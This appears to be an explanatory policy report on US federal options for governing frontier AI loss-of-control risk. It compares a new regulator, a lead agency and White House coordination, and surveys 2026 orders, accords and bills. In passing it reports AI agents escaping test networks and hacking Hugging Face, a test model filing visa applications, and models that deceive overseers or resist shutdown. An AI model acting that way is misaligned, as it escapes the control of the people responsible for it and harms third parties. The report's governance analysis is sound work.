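# Who should govern frontier AI risk in the US government: a single regulator, a lead agency or White House coordination

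## The risk, the agencies and the three models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. No part of the US government has a statutory duty to keep those models under human control. Many agencies have some stake in the issue, and people in Washington have argued for years over which should lead. In June 2023 Axios reported that no clear leader had emerged. Tom Romanoff of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, compared the situation to that of the early internet, over which more than 18 agencies eventually had some authority.

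Congress could create a single regulator with its own legal powers over AI developers. Alternatively, Congress or the president could name an existing body as the lead among several agencies. A third option is for White House staff to coordinate the existing agencies. Each approach has a current example. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in December 2026, none of them law, for a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The same department already houses a small centre that tests frontier models. In October, President Trump announced a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, headed by the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency (Ruberry,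 *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

### What loss of control means

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice against its maker's intentions does not meet this definition, because the maker can withdraw it.

Other definitions are stricter or looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only for cases where general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to be permanent.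 The definition in a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is looser still. Read literally, it covers any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares these and other definitions and finds no agreed meaning. It instead proposes three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction. The definition at the start of this passage applies from about the point where a deviation stops being easy to contain.

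The definition of a risk determines when a government body's duties begin. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an earlier form of one of the three proposals, would require developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model. Its definitions section does not explain the phrase, so a regulator or a court would have to decide what it means. If they read it broadly, the regulator would be flooded with reports of minor misbehaviour. If they read it narrowly, it might receive no report until it was too late to help.

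The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that expert opinion on how likely any of this is "varies greatly", but warns that managing the risk could take substantial preparation. Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that society will avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely. The estimate affects the choice of institution, because someone who thinks the danger is remote will prefer an arrangement that is cheap and easy to undo, while someone who expects it within a few years will want a permanent body with staff and powers already in place.

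### Why the risk crosses agencies

Suppose a company gives an unreleased AI agent a hacking exercise inside a sealed test network. The agent escapes, steals passwords and enters the systems of a firm that supplies software to power companies. For two days the developer's staff cannot find every copy of it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation would investigate the computer crime, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would warn power companies. The FTC may ask whether the developer misled customers about its product's safety, and the intelligence agencies would want to know whether a foreign government was involved or could copy the method. None of these agencies would have a duty to prevent the next loss of control.

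One such event happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) counts it among cases in which models went beyond their test environments and affected real systems.

Lawmakers and campaigners describe such events in equally mixed terms. California's frontier AI statute, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, uses terms from criminal law. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cases where an unsupervised model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a cyberattack or through conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A June 2026 amendment on file with the House Rules Committee (2026) refers instead to "loss of operational control over critical infrastructure".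 In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signers wrote both of AI models "committing cybersecurity crimes" and of companies releasing products that endanger users.

A serious case would involve still more of the government, because stopping a runaway system means cutting off what it runs on. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists data centres, networks, power supply, factories and robots. His scale of responses runs from closer monitoring and isolation of the affected machines to shutting down power and production, with catastrophic side effects that decision-makers accept to prevent something worse. No plausible AI agency would control all of these systems. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* adds that no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous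 threshold.

### Where agencies get their power

A federal agency can require a company to do something, or forbid it, only if Congress has passed a statute allowing the agency to do so. Congress also funds the agency. With authority from a statute, an agency can write binding rules, usually by publishing a draft, taking public comments and then issuing a final version. It can also investigate, and Lawfare lists subpoenas, audits and demands for documents as the usual tools.

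Within the Commerce Department, Export Enforcement investigates illegal exports under several laws and had a 2023 budget of about $88 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies Mapping AI Activities*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of Commerce, works on measurement and standards. An AI company may lawfully ignore NIST's advice on managing risk, but it must obey an export control order because a statute backs it.

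The president appoints the heads of agencies and can tell them what to work on, but cannot give them powers over companies that Congress has not granted. In June 2026 the administration became alarmed by the hacking abilities of Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. It had no statute written for the purpose, so it used export controls to bar the company from letting foreign nationals use the model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that this was in practice an order to withdraw Fable 5 from the public altogether. He calls the legal basis potentially questionable and objects that the company had no due process. The government acted quickly, but a ban on foreign users would do much less about a model that American staff were running inside the company, where a loss of control may well begin.

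White House staff are further removed from companies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates science policy. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC) run much of the interagency process, which consists of the meetings and clearances through which agencies agree on a common position. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is "responsible for implementing the president's agenda across the executive branch" (Center for American Progress, 2024). None of these offices can fine an AI developer or order it to stop.

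The White House's hold on the agencies is real but uneven. President Trump told agencies in 2019 to review their powers over AI, and in 2020 OMB told them to list the relevant statutes. Only the Department of Health and Human Services appears to have answered in detail, according to the Center for American Progress' *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*. With companies, the White House has to rely on agreement. On December 3, 2026, the chairs of the Super Intelligence Force and the leaders of AI companies set deadlines for four goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord behind those goals is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

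### Three models and how to tell them apart

Three questions separate the models: who holds legal power over developers, who can direct other agencies, and where the responsible body sits.

| Model | Who holds power over developers | Who can direct other agencies | Where the body sits | Nearest example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single regulator | The regulator, by statute | The president; the regulator itself can only ask, unless Congress provides otherwise | An independent commission, or a bureau inside a department | The regulator proposed in the FRONTIER Act |
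| Lead agency | Each agency keeps its own powers | The president; the lead organises the work but cannot give orders | An existing agency | Commerce's testing centre |
| White House coordination | The existing agencies | White House staff, in the president's name | The Executive Office of the President | The Super Intelligence Force |

The Commerce Department could house either a single regulator or a lead agency, so an agency's location there does little to show which model it follows. The department's testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The older abbreviation, CAISI, remains in use. CAISI can test a model and report that it is dangerous, but another office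 would then have to find a law under which to act. CAISI is therefore a lead agency at most, and officials have disputed even that role. According to a CNN story on the website of the television station KEYT, some in the administration wanted the National Security Agency (NSA) to handle testing, while others thought CAISI was the only agency with the right staff.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, would create a single regulator, although it would sit inside the Department of Commerce and its head would answer to a Cabinet secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write rules, receive incident reports and license the private auditors who check the largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or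 internal use of a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal body could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The regulator would not handle all enforcement, however, because the Attorney General would be the one to go to court over a developer's failure to report.

An earlier draft of the same legislation, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have changed CAISI by statute from a possible lead agency into a regulator. Bullock explains that the draft would have moved the centre out of NIST, authorised $100 million a year for it and given it power to make rules. A shift toward White House coordination can happen without a new law. PBS News reported in November that officials had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office.

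Congress can also mix the models, for instance by creating a regulator while the NSC staff keep running the interagency meetings. The choice is then which body is accountable for loss of control when the others disagree or do nothing.

### Seven tests

The three governance models differ first in *access to information*. A responsible body needs to learn about failures in AI models the public has never seen. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) observes that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. A legal duty to report incidents would change that, provided someone can check the reports.

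Checking them takes technical skill, which is scarce. Duffy, Nguyen and Tabassi write that expertise has become concentrated in the private sector and that there is no settled science of frontier testing. Nguyen and Tabassi once held senior AI posts at the NSA and NIST respectively. CNN reported that CAISI had roughly 30 staff and annual funding below $15 million. Its British counterpart had three times as many staff.

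*Power to stop a developer* means the power to issue an order that binds the company and covers models in internal use. It is separate from *power to move other agencies*, and a body may have one without the other. A regulator with full power to stop a developer may be unable to get a power grid isolated or an intelligence report shared. White House staff can press for both, but they need the departments to cooperate. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

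*Speed* means both how quickly a body can be set up and how quickly it can react once an incident begins, and an agency could be good at one and poor at the other. The Super Intelligence Force went from announcement to its first deadlines in two months, whereas most measures in the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues judge the strongest of the three proposals, would take 18 months to start. On reaction time, Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. For accidental failures, he therefore wants engineers to install automatic cut-offs beforehand, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. For a system that actively resists, he wants deliberate escalation, authorised at national-security level.

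*Durability* is how well an arrangement survives a change of president. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in 2023, and President Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. A statute is harder to undo, but an agency may still put little effort into carrying it out. All three proposals would put the Commerce Department in charge, and Bullock points out that its current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

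The last test is *accountability*, meaning whether companies, courts, Congress and the public can find out what the body did and contest it. Under the July FRONTIER text, every emergency order would state its reasons, and Congress would receive a copy. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government bore the burden of proof. Under a voluntary accord, by contrast, a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and a judge has no order to review.

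## Who handles frontier AI risk in the federal government in late 2026

The Trump administration put together the current arrangement between June and October 2026. It consists of an executive order, a presidential memorandum to the national security agencies, the Super Intelligence Force and an accord with six companies. Congress passed none of it, so each part relies on powers agencies already had or on the companies' consent.

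### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, after a postponement in May reported in Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computers. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, had 30 days to prioritize protecting its own systems. CISA also had 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. OMB had to look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws, and the federal personnel office had 60 days to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

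Treasury was assigned to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators pool the software flaws they find, confirm them and decide which to patch first. Treasury had done little on AI policy before 2026. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, that changed with Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model.

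In July the White House (2026) named the clearinghouse GOLD EAGLE and announced that it had begun taking in vulnerabilities, using the government's existing authorities and resources. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Treasury had not specifically asked for money in the 2027 budget to run it. GOLD EAGLE handles software flaws that a human or AI attacker could exploit, but not reports of AI systems disobeying their developers.

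Section 3 of the order, which covers frontier models, made three officials jointly responsible: the Treasury Secretary, the NSA director on behalf of the Department of War, and the CISA director on behalf of Homeland Security. They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and others in the Department of War.

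The same three officials had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company could ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. The company could then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". It could also help the government choose those partners, who would use their early access to secure critical infrastructure.

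The three officials had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the science adviser and the Commerce Department (through NIST). Horizon reports that Commerce's small part surprised some observers because CAISI already had testing agreements with the frontier developers and a mandate to lead evaluations of national security capabilities. The order gives the NSC no role.

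The section's closing disclaimer says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A company that ignores the framework and releases its model on schedule therefore breaks no rule. The order also places no duty on a company whose model the NSA director designates as covered.

It is also unclear who is in charge. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as lead agency for the benchmark and Treasury as lead for the framework, while the order names the three officials without ranking them. Neither reading gives anyone the lead on frontier AI as a whole.

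### Why loss of control falls outside the order

The order's test for whether a model is covered measures only its "advanced cyber capabilities", regardless of whether it obeys its developers. A model that deceives its overseers or resists being switched off is therefore not covered if its hacking score is low.

Hacking skill is a reasonable proxy for danger. An agent usually has to hack its way out of a sealed test network, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face in July, and a hacking benchmark might well have flagged the models involved. But such a benchmark measures what a model can do when asked. To assess the risk of losing control of a model, officials also need to know what it will do on its own, which requires different tests and a look at how the developer monitors the model at work.

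The review also starts late, at most 30 days before a planned release to partners. By then, the developer's own staff may have been running the model for months. The July agents escaped during an evaluation, and a pre-release review does not address escapes during testing.

The Congressional Research Service says the order appears to shift attention from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 order had dealt with AI safety. The Service also warns that the new order could leave gaps even on security, because major developers might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

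The order's only punitive section told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, under the statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. Those cases require a person with a criminal purpose. When a developer loses control of an agent, nobody at the company meant it to break in, and the main computer-crime statute mostly covers people who gain access knowingly or intentionally.

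### The framework that companies saw and the public did not

On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been finished by its deadline, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff went through it with the companies the next day. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement, though the public still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

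The known details of the framework come from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Various administration officials would review the model, with no single office in charge.

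"National security risks" is a broader phrase than "cyber capabilities", and reviewers could read it to include loss of control. But the government would see little of the early versions that developers test internally, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download and which developers cannot recall once released.

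Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). On September 9, 28 groups, from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Its signatories add that Congress needs to see the framework to write its own safeguards.

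Companies have cooperated anyway. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model that month, Forlini writes. Companies also share models through an older channel at the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements giving NIST access to major new models, and in May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate theirs before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

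Goodwill may not be the only reason developers take part in voluntary reviews. The June export controls on Fable 5 also covered a second Anthropic model, Mythos 5, and the administration let the two back on the market only after working with the company on their security. A developer considering skipping a review would have that example in mind. However, the threat of such controls is blunt and works best when a company wants to sell the product.

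### What the national security agencies received

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced a Biden memorandum on the same subject. Its main purpose is to get advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. It also requires the systems they use to be "robust, steerable, controllable", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet*.

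That standard comes much closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the June order. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes it to mean that agencies must test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off when it goes wrong. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the national security agencies are to enforce the standard by building their own testing capacity, writing their demands into contracts and holding commanders and agency heads accountable for the results. Under Biden, a civilian standards body did the testing. An agency must now end its contract with a company that repeatedly limits government use of its technology.

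All of this applies to AI that the government buys and uses. The memorandum provides only for partnerships with the companies' own laboratories. The NSA's AI Security Center can help willing developers secure their data centres, vet their staff and run joint exercises in attacking their models. The Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence collection on foreign AI. Neither the NSA nor the Director has the authority to inspect an American company's model without its consent, or to stop the company from running it.

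One clause requires agencies to ensure that no outside party can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. After a dispute with Anthropic over the uses of its models, the administration wanted to prevent companies from having a "kill switch" over the military. But the clause could also slow the response to a failure, because a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in a model would need approval before changing or switching off the military's copy.

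### The September accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and he ordered agencies to adopt it the same day. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting on the framework, did not sign.

The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). First, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should check them again. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports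 from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

On paper, the accord covers more of the loss-of-control problem than the executive order does. It applies during training, before any pre-release review has begun, and it names unintended hacking, which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed. Its enforcement is weak because it creates no regulatory requirement and every layer except the external auditor belongs to the company. The auditor reports its findings to the company's board, and none of the four layers includes a government official.

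Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord's text leaves room for later laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that participants disagreed about how much remained to be done. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

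### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Clayton shares the leadership with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, who oversees technology at the Pentagon. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its job is to coordinate the federal effort both to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests.

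None of the four leaders comes from Treasury, Homeland Security or Commerce. Geller (2026) writes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which helped design the June framework, is "nowhere to be seen" in the new project. Horizon noted in June that CISA had already lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. Its absence would matter most if an AI agent were out of control in the network of a power company or a hospital. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, is the main link between the June order and the October task force. The order requires other officials to consult him, and he and Clayton now run the task force's working group on the accord.

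The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends on about February 12, 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three areas of risk. They are the security of computer systems and essential services, biological threats and other dual-use technology, and "model control and accountability". Earlier policy already covered the first two. The third puts loss of control on the federal agenda, at least as a subject for study. As of June, Sacks co-chaired the council, and its members included Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who later signed the accord.

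The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the task force had already announced what looked like a new rule. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. Officials processed none of them, and the model had not compromised any government system. The next day, in a statement given to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) for *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, the task force said that all AI companies must report such incidents and fix the causes. It described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step.

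Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force's leaders then warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action. Michael is to build the system companies will use to send early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

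Companies that want government contracts or fear another export control order have good reason to comply. But a company runs little legal risk if it keeps quiet about an embarrassing failure in its own laboratory, and the task force has no auditors of its own to discover the failure. Anthropic's first visa application dated from May, five months before the State Department heard of it.

The December 3 deadlines follow from the accord. Companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the month as the accord's third layer of control. The task force has to ask another agency to act on the audits, no matter who reads them. CAISI could help interpret the technical findings, but it cannot issue orders either.

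### Who can test, decide, order and punish

The table covers powers that the June documents assigned, that officials used or claimed in 2026, or that agencies hold under their ordinary statutes. "Test" means examining a model, and "decide" means making an official finding about it or its developer. "Order" and "punish" refer to action against a company. The final row counts only powers that apply to loss of control itself, whether or not anyone has also broken export, consumer or criminal law.

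| Body | Test | Decide | Order | Punish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSA | With the developer's consent | Whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| Treasury and CISA | With the developer's consent, under the framework | **Empty** (the NSA director consults CISA) | **Empty** (CISA's directives bind civilian agencies only) | **Empty** |
| CAISI | With the developer's consent | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** |
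| Commerce, through export controls | **Empty** | Whether foreign access needs a licence | Bar foreign access to a model | Penalties for illegal exports |
| Department of War and intelligence agencies, as customers | Systems they buy | Whether to use a system | **Empty** (contract terms only) | End a contract |
| FTC | **Empty** | Whether a practice is unfair or deceptive | Stop that practice | Fines, mostly for breaking an earlier order or rule |
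| Justice Department | **Empty** | Whether to prosecute | **Empty** | Seek criminal penalties in court |
| Super Intelligence Force | **Empty** | **Empty** | Demands incident reports, with no stated means of enforcement | **Empty** |
| Any body, for loss of control as such | With the developer's consent | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** |

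## The case for a single frontier AI regulator

No federal official can order a developer to halt a model because it is slipping out of control, so Congress has nobody to hold responsible if that happens. The NSA director could say that the model scored below the hacking threshold, the FTC chairman that the company had misled no customers, and the head of CAISI that the company had never offered the model for testing, and all three might be right. Supporters of a single regulator see this gap in responsibility as the central defect of the present arrangement. Better coordination would not fix it, because there would still be no official responsible for preventing the failure.

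Members of Congress tend to make the case by attacking self-regulation. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). She complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff compared AI to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

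Existing law also applies at the wrong point, once AI is part of a product with a particular use. The Food and Drug Administration can review an AI system that a company sells to diagnose patients, and aviation regulators can review one that helps to fly an aircraft. But a frontier model has no particular use, and it can do harm before it has any customers. The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face in July, for example, were being tested at the time. Supporters therefore want the law to cover the model itself and the company that trains it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, takes this approach. It defines catastrophic risk to cover the development and storage of a model as well as its release, and to include disasters in which a model evades its developer's control.

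That reasoning supports a new law more than a new body, since Congress could pass the law and divide enforcement among several agencies. The case for a single regulator rests more on the shortage of people who can do the work. If Congress spread CAISI's staff of roughly 30 over ten agencies, each would have about three. There are also few companies to watch. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology on one blueprint for regulation, counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so a single team could get to know how each trains and monitors its models.

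A lead agency could also pool testers and lend them to whichever department needed them, but it could not make a company open its records. A regulator's testers can demand those records, whereas CAISI sees only what developers agree to show it.

### Who has called for one

Early proposals called for licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government later came to oppose state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Agreement narrowed to the more modest demand that developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

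Some senators continued to support the older idea. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* of 2024, whose cosponsors included Angus King and Maggie Hassan, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an Under Secretary for AI Safety, but it did not become law. The July FRONTIER text would create almost the same post, with "Security" in place of "Safety" in the title.

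That bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that seven weeks later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill. Two more members of each party joined them. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies the bill as H.R. 9925. Some of its backers are unenthusiastic about a powerful central office. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes private verification of AI systems, told Capitol Releases that freezing a perfect set of rules in place would not work. He preferred "a competitive market of independent verifiers".

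Others want to go much further. A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed six principles for governing frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*). The same month Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

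A company can favour a federal law without favouring a strong regulator. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) examined a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. He judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thought the draft might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is today.

### The three bills compared

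All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. They differ on who examines the models and what a developer must show before it can go ahead.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Stage | Introduced in July, revised in November | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who acts for the government | An Under Secretary for AI Security; the Secretary of Commerce signs emergency orders (July text) | A new regulator in Commerce | CAISI sets limits; the Secretary of Commerce can block models |
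| Who examines models | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer needs before release | A published report on the model (July text) | The government's approval | Compliance with government safety standards |
| How the government blocks a model | Emergency order | Refusing approval | Blocking release, or an emergency order |

The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on disclosure and outside checks. Its July text sorts developers into three tiers, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan:

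- Any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) must publish a report on each new model and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents.
- A company that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years must publish a safety framework, pass through an annual audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally.
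- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a company must also hire a licensed verifier, which can see its unredacted records at any time.

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. Developers that break these rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The verifier, a private firm, would judge whether a company has reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that promised enormous medical or economic gains could therefore pass despite a sizeable chance of disaster. Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

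The July text also had little on containing AI agents, even though the bill was introduced in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. A safety framework must deal with the theft of model weights and the response to incidents, but the listed requirements do not mention sealing off test environments. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's original cosponsors, pushed to add language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan's November revision added a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor on its own. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that the revision also made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

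Schiff's MONITOR Act revives the licensing idea of 2023 by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would put the burden of persuasion on the developer, whereas the July FRONTIER text lets a company release a model unless the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk and can defend that finding at a hearing. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. If so, Congress would be adopting the administration's practice since the Fable 5 episode rather than the policy in its June executive order, which expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Like the review in the June order, approval at release would come too late to catch failures during internal use.

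The SAFE AI Act would start earlier, with government evaluators working inside the companies and testing models before developers deploy them internally or externally. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much goes into developing them, and require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other bill offers a comparable tool against recursive self-improvement. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company like Hugging Face could seek compensation without waiting for the regulator to act.

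The July FRONTIER text deals with other agencies mostly by dividing up the work. State attorneys general who opt in can receive incident reports and, like the US Attorney General, take violators to court. The summary doesn't mention any requirement that the NSA, CISA or the intelligence agencies share information with the Under Secretary or carry out a request.

The starting dates vary even within a single bill. Under the July text, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue the main rules, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. MONITOR's licensing system could not work until someone decided what a developer must prove to get approval.

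### Drawing the boundary

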